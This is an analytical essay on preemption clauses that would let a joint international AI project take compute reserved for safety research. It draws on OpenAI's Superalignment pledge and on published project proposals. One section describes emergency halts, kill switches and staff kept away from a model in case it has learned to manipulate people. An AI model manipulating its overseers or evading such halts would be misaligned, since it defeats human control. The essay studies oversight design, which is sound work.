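# Preemption clauses that let a joint AI project reclaim reserved safety compute in an emergency

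## What a reserved safety share and a preemption clause are

A reserved safety share is the part of an AI project's computing power that its rules guarantee to alignment and safety research. This research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to limit the damage when they do not. A preemption clause sets out who in the project may take that computing power for other work, when, and on what terms. It is a kind of escape clause, a rule that lets a party suspend a commitment in stated circumstances.

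In a joint project, several states, or states and companies together, would own and run a single effort to build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. No such project exists. The reserved safety share is also a proposal, although scientists, policy groups and at least one AI company have suggested figures for something similar.

### Three uses for the same chips

"Compute" is short for computing power. Physically, it consists of accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. A convenient unit is the accelerator-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Real fleets mix chips of different makes and ages. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they split their compute, after converting every chip's hours into those of a common standard, such as Nvidia's H100.

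A developer needs accelerators to train new models and to serve users, since every answer a model gives takes some computation. Safety research needs them too, which may be less obvious. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), notes that some lines of safety research take large amounts of compute, either for experiments done in advance or while a model is running, for instance to monitor it better. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the competition between these uses as a sum:

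x + s + i = 1

Here x is the fraction of compute used for capability research (making models stronger), s is the fraction used for safety research, and i is the fraction used to serve customers. Any increase in s must reduce x or i.

That bookkeeping matters because developers do not have chips to spare. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. Using the filing, Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of the year. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Anthropic runs all of its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and told investors that customers wanted more than it could supply. The Indian Express reported in *$2 trillion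 valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) that the company also acknowledged in the filing that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

A developer also can't quickly buy enough compute to cover a shortage. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and typically pays more per unit for compute it needs at short notice. A sudden, week-long need will therefore be met mostly with chips the developer already has, and whoever was using those chips will lose them.

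### Why the guarantee would sit in the charter

The most concrete sketch of a joint project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries important to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands and Japan. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

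The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority for a list of major decisions, including the choice of developer, the deployment of a model and amendments to the treaty itself. Dividing the compute between uses is not on that list, so a simple majority would decide it, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. The United States could therefore remove a safety share on its own if the share existed only in the project's budget, but not if it were written into the treaty. A preemption clause in the treaty would make the reserved compute easier to reclaim for a limited time and in limited circumstances, and how much easier would depend on the clause's wording.

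### Calls for a fixed safety fraction

The best-known call for a reserved safety share is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. The paper asked major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, which it described as comparable to spending on capabilities. The 2024 version kept the call. The paper argued that the technical problems are open and may not be solved in time, and that without progress on them, a developer must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept the risk. A group of Chinese and Western scientists asked for the same one-third minimum in a joint statement, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They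 also wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least that proportion.

Both calls concern money, and a fraction of the budget is not a reserved safety share, because a company could spend a third of its research budget on safety staff and still leave them waiting for chips. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had then secured comes closer. So does the AI Futures Project's plan for US law to set a minimum share of compute for safety research. The group would start at around 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities, and might later raise it to 25%. State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, which KALW reported on in October 2026 in *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026), would also require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety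 and submit to independent verification.

Actual practice is well below these figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety, as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). For research that AI itself carried out, the figure was 12%. One week is thin evidence, and these are percentages of research compute, not of all the company's compute. If the week was typical and research uses about two-thirds of the company's chips, safety received roughly 4% of the total. On the same assumption about chips, a third of research compute would be about 22% of the total.

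These percentages also depend on what counts as safety work. Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so its 6% is a cautious figure. Larsen and Dean use a stricter rule, classing compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer misclassifying harmless work as capability work to the reverse, because companies under a limit will relabel what they do. Managers of a joint project would have the same temptation, and a loose definition would let them fill the reserved share with ordinary model development without ever declaring an emergency. A preemption clause is therefore worth drafting only if the definition of safety work is strict enough that managers must declare when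 they are taking the share.

A hypothetical joint project has 100,000 identical accelerators, and its charter reserves 20% of them, or 20,000, for alignment and safety research. That share matches OpenAI's pledge and is close to the converted one-third. The reserved accelerators supply about 175 million accelerator-hours a year, or 480,000 of the project's 2.4 million a day.

The promise can mean a percentage or a fixed number of accelerators. Suppose a power failure disables 30,000 of the project's 100,000 accelerators and the project makes a pro rata cut, in which every user loses the same fraction. Safety research drops from 20,000 accelerators to 14,000. If the charter promises 20% of whatever is running, the project has kept its promise. If it promises 20,000 accelerators, the project needs a preemption clause to make the cut lawfully.

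### Two directions of preemption

Preemption means taking computing power from a user who holds it, by stopping, suspending or delaying that user's work. Shared computing centres do this daily, mostly without taking computing power that anyone was guaranteed. For example, the University of Utah's computing centre, CHPC, runs machines that individual research groups have bought. Its guide, *Slurm Job Preemption*, explains that any other user may run jobs on these machines as a guest while the owners leave them idle. When an owner submits a job, the scheduling software cancels the guest's job. The guest can have the job put back in the queue, but it starts from the beginning unless the program saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of its progress from which it can resume.

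The hypothetical project could use the same arrangement. In a week when the safety teams need only 15,000 of their accelerators, they could lend the other 5,000 to the people training the next model. Because the safety teams own the accelerators, they could preempt the training jobs, stopping them when they want the 5,000 back. Without that power, the safety teams would be unwise to lend, and the accelerators would sit idle.

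In the reverse case, the safety teams are using all 20,000 accelerators, and the project's management stops their experiments to make room for a training run or for paying users. Only this case breaks the charter's guarantee, because it takes reserved capacity from the safety teams while they are using it, so this is the case a preemption clause has to govern. If a charter used the word "preemptible" for both cases, a manager could present taking the safety teams' reserved compute as recalling a loan.

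A preemption clause gives members an alternative to abandoning the safety share in a crisis. If the rule allows no exceptions, they may drop it entirely, and nothing would oblige them to restore it afterwards. But if management can take the share whenever it is short of chips, the share is not guaranteed, because developers are short of chips most of the time. Economists who study escape clauses suggest letting a party out of its commitment, with a penalty high enough to discourage routine use.

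### The five parts of a clause

Five parts are enough to describe a preemption clause and compare it with similar rules in other fields. The settings below are examples for the hypothetical project.

| Part | What it settles | A loose setting | A tight setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that allows use of the clause | "Urgent operational need" | Loss of at least 20,000 accelerators for more than 24 hours |
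| Invoker | The person or body entitled to declare that the trigger has occurred | The head of model training | Two-thirds of the member states |
| Extent | How much of the reserved share the project may take | All 20,000 accelerators | At most 10,000 |
| Duration | How long it may keep them | Until management decides otherwise | Seven days, then a fresh decision |
| Repayment | What it owes the safety teams afterwards | Nothing | At least one hour for each hour taken, within 90 days |

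If a rule leaves one of these blank, the omission usually favours whoever takes the compute. With no end date, for example, the safety teams have to argue for the return of compute the charter promised them.

Who invokes the clause matters less when the trigger is easy to verify, as with an outage, where anyone can count the failed accelerators. But evidence of a competitor's advance may be secret or disputed, in which case the declaration depends on the invoker's judgment. If the invoker also runs the work that would gain the chips, the clause gives the safety share little protection, however grave its language.

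Extent and duration multiply. Taking 10,000 accelerators for seven days removes 1.68 million accelerator-hours, about 1% of the year's reserved total, which sounds harmless. But suppose the project does it once a month and repays nothing. The share that safety research really receives over the year is

effective share = S × (1 − f × d × (1 − r))

where S is the promised share, f the fraction of it that the project takes each time, d the fraction of the year during which it does so, and r the repayment ratio, the hours given back for each hour taken. With S at 20%, f at one half, d at 84 days in 365 and r at zero, the result is 17.7%. The project has kept within its limits on every occasion and has still used up more than a tenth of the guarantee.

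The formula also understates the loss, because stopping a job destroys whatever it has done since its last checkpoint. If the jobs on those 10,000 accelerators last saved their progress six hours earlier, stopping them wastes another 60,000 accelerator-hours. That adds under 4% to the loss from a seven-day seizure but 25% to the loss from a one-day seizure. Many short seizures therefore lose more computing time than one long seizure of the same total length, unless the clause requires enough notice for the safety teams to save their work.

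Setting r at 1 brings the yearly average back to 20%, but hours returned later may be worth less. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces every subsequent risk, so the earlier it is gained, the more it protects. Gan also assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months and that safety progress depends on safety's share of compute, not the absolute amount. On those assumptions, a project that takes 10,000 of its 100,000 accelerators from safety research for a week cuts safety's share by ten percentage points for that week. Six months later the project owns 200,000 accelerators, so returning the same number of accelerator-hours over a week restores only five points. Restoring all ten would require a repayment ratio of 2. Nobody has measured these modelling assumptions, and a project whose fleet grew more slowly would need to return less to offset growth.

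## Emergency powers in the published proposals for a joint AI project

Five published proposals describe a single, centralised AI project in some detail. None reserves a fraction of the compute for safety research, so none contains a preemption clause. The proposals do describe who would govern the project, who could stop its work in an emergency and how it would stay ahead of rivals. A preemption clause would have to fit into those arrangements.

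Two of the five proposals would put the United States at the head of a group of allies. Forethought's would give members votes in proportion to their investment. The other, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), describes a partnership of the US government, allied governments and Western AI companies, and compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but not enough to compete alone with the United States or China. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one developer for the whole world and a ban on advanced AI development anywhere else. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse,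 2025) describes a project that would belong to the US government alone. Although this is not a joint project, its emergency procedures are by far the most detailed of the five.

| Proposal | Who divides the compute | Guaranteed safety share | Emergency powers | If a rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Members, by simple majority of weighted votes | None | Leaders of every founding member have access to kill switches in the data centres | No procedure |
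| Belfield | Not stated; the US government would take most decisions | None | None | No procedure |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Not stated; probably appointed leaders | None | None | No procedure; the partnership would start behind |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Not stated | None, though safety is the core mandate | The project stops building if it cannot prove safety; no named decision-maker | No procedure; a global ban should leave no rivals |
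| Hastings-Woodhouse | Not stated; a board approves the largest training runs | None | Technical staff or the President can halt training | A special division prepares a plan |

### Who would divide the compute

Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid the slow consensus procedures of some earlier multinational projects. Member states would oversee the partnership, but appointed leaders would run it with a good deal of autonomy and could deploy resources quickly. Those leaders would presumably allocate the chips, which would be few at first. The memo puts the computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. Even pooled, those 79,000 would have been fewer than the hypothetical project's 100,000 accelerators, and a 20% safety share would have been about 16,000. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote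 the memo, had called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but the memo contains only a general commitment to responsible development, with no figure.

A safety share could still matter in MAGIC, although the consortium's core mandate would be to build AI as safely as possible, even if that took longer. MAGIC would first try to make provably safe models about as capable as existing ones, and only then slowly make them more capable. This mandate covers the whole project but does not determine how many chips each experiment gets. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a case where this would matter. Researchers might find a way to get the same capability from a smaller, easier-to-control model, and someone could then use the method to make the largest models much more powerful. If all of MAGIC's work counts as safety work, so does using the method to make the largest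 models more powerful.

### Who could stop the work

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from the possibility that a model becomes dangerous during training, when only the technical staff could notice. Any of them, however junior, could therefore have the training run halted by a designated contact. Senior employees would take turns as the contact, and whoever was on duty would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

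The initial halt would last only a short time unless others agreed with it. The employee might have to send written reasons within the hour to two internal teams, one for compliance and one for estimating risk. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official a few hours later. The board would then decide whether to extend the pause. Before training could resume, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is acceptably safe. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that resuming should require a supermajority of the board.

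An employee who can pause the project immediately could abuse that power to sabotage it. A milder version would let staff only request a pause, but Hastings-Woodhouse considers the immediate power more cautious while nobody can rule out a loss of control within hours. Industry has precedents for such a power. Toyota, for example, lets anyone on a production line pull a cord that stops it.

The President could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so the President could not switch anything off remotely and would have to go through the same contact.

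Congress would give the board binding authority over whether to train a large model above a new compute threshold and whether to use a new model for particular research inside the project. Its members would be civilian technical experts. The appointment process would follow that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for which the President nominates and the Senate confirms up to five members, with no more than three from one party. Unlike the proposed board, the nuclear board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy can reject.

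These powers would protect a reserved safety share only by accident. Suppose management takes 10,000 accelerators from the safety teams and adds them to a training run. The board has to approve the larger run if it crosses a new compute threshold, but not if the extra accelerators only finish an approved run sooner, because the total computation stays the same. A charter could close this gap by requiring board approval for any use of the reserved share.

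### CRITIC as a model for declaring an emergency

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC (Critical Information Communications) for urgent warnings. US agencies have used this system since 1959 to send intelligence about urgent threats to the President and other top officials. CRITIC cables automatically take precedence over others. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

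The most detailed public description of CRITIC cables dates from 1979. Any government official could write one, but only the National Security Agency (NSA) could transmit it to its final recipients. An automated system delivered it to all of them at once and overrode less urgent traffic. The State Department still holds exercises that aim to deliver a cable in under ten minutes. In the version for an AI project, contractors could write cables too, and the NSA could send them to the President and the relevant teams.

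CRITIC is thus a kind of preemption rule, although it takes over communication lines instead of accelerators. A charter could copy its separation between the person who reports an emergency and the office that gives the report priority. It could also copy CRITIC's simultaneous delivery, so that the safety teams would hear of a proposed seizure at the same time as the managers who wanted the accelerators, and could start saving their work.

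CRITIC, which gives urgent cables priority over others, doesn't need a repayment rule because a delayed cable arrives only a little late and its sender loses almost nothing. Safety teams would lose far more if the project seized their reserved compute for a week, so an emergency priority rule for compute also needs to require repayment.

### What would change with several member states

An act of Congress can bind a US project but not other governments. In a joint project, the board's authority would have to come from the treaty, and the members would have to agree on who appoints the board. A CRITIC-style channel would also need to change, because if the NSA alone could transmit warnings, every other member would depend on one country's intelligence agency for news of an emergency. A joint duty office could deliver each warning to all members at once.

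The President's power to halt training would be easier to share. Forethought would give leaders of every founding member access to kill switches, mainly to stop the United States from taking full control of the data centres. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse. As an alternative, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own. That might deter a takeover, but it would help little in a dispute over the safety share, because a government that wanted 10,000 accelerators returned to the safety teams would be unlikely to destroy accelerators to get them.

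Intelligence about rivals would cause more trouble. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a geopolitics division, perhaps in the Defense Department, to track other countries' progress and plan for crises. It would be strictly separate from the teams building AI, who might otherwise exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious. A more recent false alarm came in January 2025, when US technology shares plunged after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance was predictable from existing trends.

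The division would draw up detailed plans for five crises, including a pause in the US project and the arrival of AGI in China. For the pause, Hastings-Woodhouse outlines a response of telling China, offering evidence of the danger and seeking a treaty. For Chinese AGI, Hastings-Woodhouse says only to prepare, and doesn't say whether safety research should give up its compute.

The other proposals focus on preventing a rival from catching up. Forethought would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, so that the project could slow down at crucial points. Countries that kept training their own frontier models would lose access to AI-related trade. Belfield relies on the allies' control of the chip supply to keep a clear lead. MAGIC depends on its worldwide ban. *Taking control* (2023), which also advocates the consortium, adds a global cap on compute to keep the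 consortium out of a race. Abecassis and colleagues argue that their partnership would be worthwhile even if it never led. Its managers could hardly treat a competitor's lead as an emergency, because a competitor would be ahead from the first day.

Members might disagree about whether prevention had failed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that different governments will probably judge the balance of power differently. They also argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A clause that let the project take safety compute whenever its members believed they were in a race could therefore take effect by mistake.

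The members would not all see the same evidence. Five of the nine founding members in Forethought's proposal belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, but the four chosen for their part in the chip supply, among them South Korea and Germany, do not. If six of the nine had to agree that a rival was close, at least one government outside Five Eyes would have to agree, possibly on the basis of intelligence that its partners were reluctant to share. If China joined, as Forethought would encourage it to, the suspected rival might itself be a member with a vote.

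### Powers to stop and powers to speed up

Nearly all the emergency powers in these proposals are powers to stop something. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives as examples of emergency measures suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of models and freezing financial flows. A preemption clause that management could use against a rival would instead take compute from safety research to make AI more capable sooner.

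The nearest precedent in this literature comes from the Manhattan Project. Belfield recounts that its head, Leslie Groves, had an "AAA priority" for requesting critical materials in a near-command economy. The Defense Production Act, a US law still in force, similarly lets the government require companies to fill its orders before any others. Both powers are open-ended claims on other people's supplies, and neither was designed to protect a share that the organisation using it had promised to someone else.

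It makes sense to grant the power to halt training more freely than the power to take the safety teams' accelerators, mainly because a manager gets ahead by taking accelerators but falls behind schedule by halting a run. The compute lost to a mistake is a weaker reason. If the hypothetical project halts a run on 50,000 accelerators for a week, training loses 8.4 million accelerator-hours, five times what safety research would lose if the project seized 10,000 accelerators for the same week.

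But a halted run frees those 50,000 accelerators for other work, and none of the five proposals has a rule for assigning them. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers should use the time gained by slowing down for safety research. A charter could apply this by having the project lend the idle accelerators to the safety teams, who would need them anyway to work out whether training could safely resume. The halt would also be a convenient time to return any hours the project still owed those teams from an earlier seizure.

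Speeding up, by contrast, achieves little in a short time. In Gan's main scenario, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. Suppose the hypothetical project has 50,000 accelerators on capability research and adds 10,000 from the safety teams. Then

new pace ÷ old pace = √(60,000 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 1.095

and a week of research yields about 16 hours' worth of extra progress. Even if pace rose in full proportion to compute, the gain would be only 34 hours. At the square-root rate, the project would have to keep the accelerators for a year to gain five weeks. A seizure limited to seven days is therefore very unlikely to decide a race, and one long enough to matter would leave the safety teams with half their promised share for most of the year. Management could also get exactly the same acceleration by taking 10,000 accelerators from paying users, and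 a clause could require it to do that first.

### Whether voting by investment would protect the safety share

Belfield considers three ways for members of a joint project to decide: by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes that partly reflect contributions, as at the World Bank. Each risks deadlock or a result that the United States opposes. Belfield therefore thinks it more likely that the US government would decide and consult its allies. The allies could complain or leave. Leaving is a serious threat from a country that makes essential chips or chipmaking equipment, but it is out of proportion to a single seven-day seizure, even one in a long series.

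Member countries would have votes under Forethought's proposal. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, and 10% would go to countries in good standing. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. With 52%, the United States could invoke the preemption clause alone under a simple-majority rule.

With a two-thirds requirement, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points of the vote to pass a decision. Opponents would need just over a third of all votes to block it, or about 70% of the votes that the United States does not hold. The other founders do not have enough votes to do this by themselves. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, so any four of the nine could block one, even if each held less than 2% of the equity. The draft treaty in the appendix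 omits this second requirement.

The draft is also unclear about how to count votes. Companies may buy some of the last 23% of the equity, but they cannot vote. If they bought all of it, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. This is just over the two-thirds needed to amend the treaty, so the United States could delete the safety share alone. It could also have this majority at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%. Weighted voting would reliably protect the safety share only if the United States wanted to keep it, since its 52% is enough to block any proposal.

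A minority would be better off if the accelerators were returned automatically, because it would not have to win a vote to recover them. In Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure, stopped work resumes only if a supermajority agrees. A preemption clause could likewise return the accelerators to the safety teams after seven days unless two-thirds of the founders, with one vote each, agreed to an extension.

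Hardware might eventually enforce such a vote. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, but engineers still have to develop the technology. A similar lock could prevent the reserved accelerators from being used for anything except safety research. Requiring every member's approval would be too strict, because one government could block a justified seizure during a power failure. Forethought suggests a more workable threshold for another purpose, requiring two-thirds of the founding members to agree before anyone could decrypt the project's models.

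## OpenAI's promised 20% for alignment and its moves of research compute to products

None of the five proposals for a joint project promises safety research a share of the compute. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised one in July 2023 but closed the team it had set up for the work less than a year later. In 2025 it moved computing capacity from research to its products because its chips could not meet demand for making pictures with ChatGPT. Its executives did not have to declare an emergency in either case.

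### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI announced the promise together with a new team, Superalignment, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years and promised to devote 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date" to this work over the same period.

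The plan needed a lot of compute. The team would build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at great scale to help align more capable systems. To check the method, researchers would automate the search for problematic behaviour and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught the worst misalignment.

AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quoted a tweet in which Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". That phrase leaves out the qualifier "secured to date", so anyone who read only the tweet could reasonably have expected OpenAI to commit a fifth of its future compute as well. That would be a much larger promise, because OpenAI's compute is growing.

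### Refused requests and the end of the team

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. Its share of OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, was far smaller. Between budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

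In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that a lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting compute. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever did not return to work, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, the pledge was weaker still, because even Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, could not get it honoured.

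Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned a few days later. As Fortune (2024) reported, Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then closed the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would be moved to other work. In a joint post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that the company would put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe.

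Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Leike's public posts support the sources' account of a compute shortage, though he gave no percentage.

That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI in a letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He added that the company had always meant the commitment for safety work in general, not for one team. Altman made the same point in a post that NDTV reproduced, promising at least 20% for safety efforts "across the entire company".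 Neither man said how much compute safety research had received so far.

The 2023 announcement partly supports them. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but also expected many other teams to contribute. However, it promised the compute for one problem, aligning superintelligent AI, and described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, disinformation and bias. The 2024 wording, "safety efforts", could cover all of that, so OpenAI could meet the later version of its promise partly with work that the 2023 version had treated as separate. A joint project could do the same unless its charter defined the purpose of the reserved share as well as its size.

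### A fifth of what, and by when

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The difference is large. Suppose the hypothetical joint project had made OpenAI's promise when it owned 100,000 accelerators. It would owe the safety teams these amounts, in millions of accelerator-hours:

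| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 701 |
| 5% in each year | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 175 |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 9 | 9 | 9 | 149 | 175 |

A manager who gave the safety teams 2% in the first year would have delivered a tenth of what the steady 20% required and twice what the last reading required. Under the last reading, nobody could have shown in May 2024 that OpenAI had broken its promise, however few chips the team had received by then, because the company's four years end in July 2027.

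The denominator was unclear too. "Secured" could mean chips that OpenAI was already using, or also chips that it had under contract for later delivery. "To date" is clearer, since it fixes the denominator in July 2023, but it also makes the promise shrink as the company grows. If the fleet doubles every T years, then after t years

promised share of the current fleet = 20% × 2^(−t/T)

If the fleet doubles every year, the promised 20% falls to 10% of the fleet after one year and 1.25% after four. If it doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the share is 5% after one year and less than 0.1% after four. These figures are illustrative because OpenAI did not publish the size of its fleet in 2023, but they show that a company could keep the exact terms of this promise while safety research became a negligible part of its work.

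A joint project could avoid most of this by promising its safety teams 20% of its current fleet each calendar month. With a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, that would be 14.6 million accelerator-hours a month. The teams would know within weeks if they had received less.

### Refusing compute without declaring an emergency

An ordinary preemption clause would not have helped the Superalignment team, because the team never held the 20% it was promised. It had to request compute, and executives could refuse without naming a trigger, setting an end date or later making up the lost compute.

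The quarterly budget probably did more damage than the flex refusals. Flex compute was an extra, and a team that already had its full share could have managed without it. In the hypothetical project, if the quarterly budget gave the safety teams 5,000 accelerators instead of 20,000, they would lose nearly 33 million accelerator-hours in one quarter. That is almost 20 times the loss from a declared seizure of 10,000 accelerators for seven days. If a preemption clause covered only the seizure, management could take much more compute, and more easily, by cutting the quarterly budget.

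The charter should therefore treat any budget below the promised share as a use of the clause, subject to the same rules on who can invoke it, how long it lasts and how the compute is returned. It would also help to give the safety teams their accelerators by default, as the University of Utah's scheduling software does for research groups that own machines. Management would then have to act to take the compute, which would leave a record of when it did so.

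The Superalignment team's 25 people may not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute in their first months. That could justify increasing the team's share gradually, or lending its unused chips to other teams. But it does not explain why executives refused the team's requests for compute while the team was still far below 20%.

Sutskever's part in the story suggests that a safety share that depends on one influential person can disappear when that person leaves or loses an unrelated dispute. A joint project would face the same risk if its safety share depended on a sympathetic director or a single member government.

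### The image surge of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. It became popular at once, especially for redrawing photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Altman wrote that OpenAI's chips were "melting" and announced temporary limits on how many images people could make. On 31 March he said that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. By 3 April, more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images, according to Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

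Altman later said that OpenAI had borrowed computing capacity from research to cope with the demand and had slowed some other features. Brockman described moving compute from research to deployment and called it "sacrificing the future for the present". Their remarks are good evidence that OpenAI moves compute from research to products at short notice, but both men were talking about research in general, so the remarks don't show that safety research lost any.

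This was much closer to preemption than the refusals of 2023 and 2024, because researchers had been using the capacity. The trigger was demand beyond what the company could serve, and its own executives decided how to respond. "Borrowed" suggests that research would get the capacity back, but does not specify how much or when. Researchers whose experiments have slipped by a month may also want more than the same number of hours in return.

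OpenAI has a fair case for moving research compute to products. It could hardly have predicted that an image feature would attract so many people in a week, and developers order most of their capacity long in advance. The company also needs the revenue. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. Users who come for the image feature may become paying customers, and their money can buy chips for research.

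Whether safety research gains from moving its compute to products depends on what the promised share is a percentage of. Suppose the joint project takes 10,000 accelerators from the safety teams for a week to serve a surge in demand, and the extra revenue later buys 1,000 more accelerators. If the charter reserves 20% of the current fleet for safety, the safety teams get 200 of the new accelerators, which make up the lost computing time in 350 days. If it reserves 20% of the fleet "to date", meaning as of the promise, as OpenAI did, the safety teams get none of the new accelerators and the extra revenue never makes up their loss.

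OpenAI also reduced the load by limiting the number of images people could make. A joint project could be required to impose such limits during a demand peak before it took compute from the reserved share.

### The "code red" of December 2025

Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, beat OpenAI's models on many tests. At the start of December, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red" and had to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. These were all commercial projects, so the list is not evidence that safety research lost compute.

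The code red would be a poor model for a charter's trigger, though, because strong releases by competitors are normal in this industry. Some companies' safety rules also allow for a competitor's moves, but Altman was using his ordinary authority as chief executive and did not have to meet any written test. A joint project that could take the reserved share on the same grounds might do so several times a year.

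The priority given to ChatGPT continued to cause friction, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) linked it to the departure of senior employees. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the criticism, saying in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how much went to safety, which could have received a large part of the research compute or almost none. The same article reported that researchers at OpenAI, as at other large technology companies, had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", which put them in much the same position as the Superalignment team had been in.

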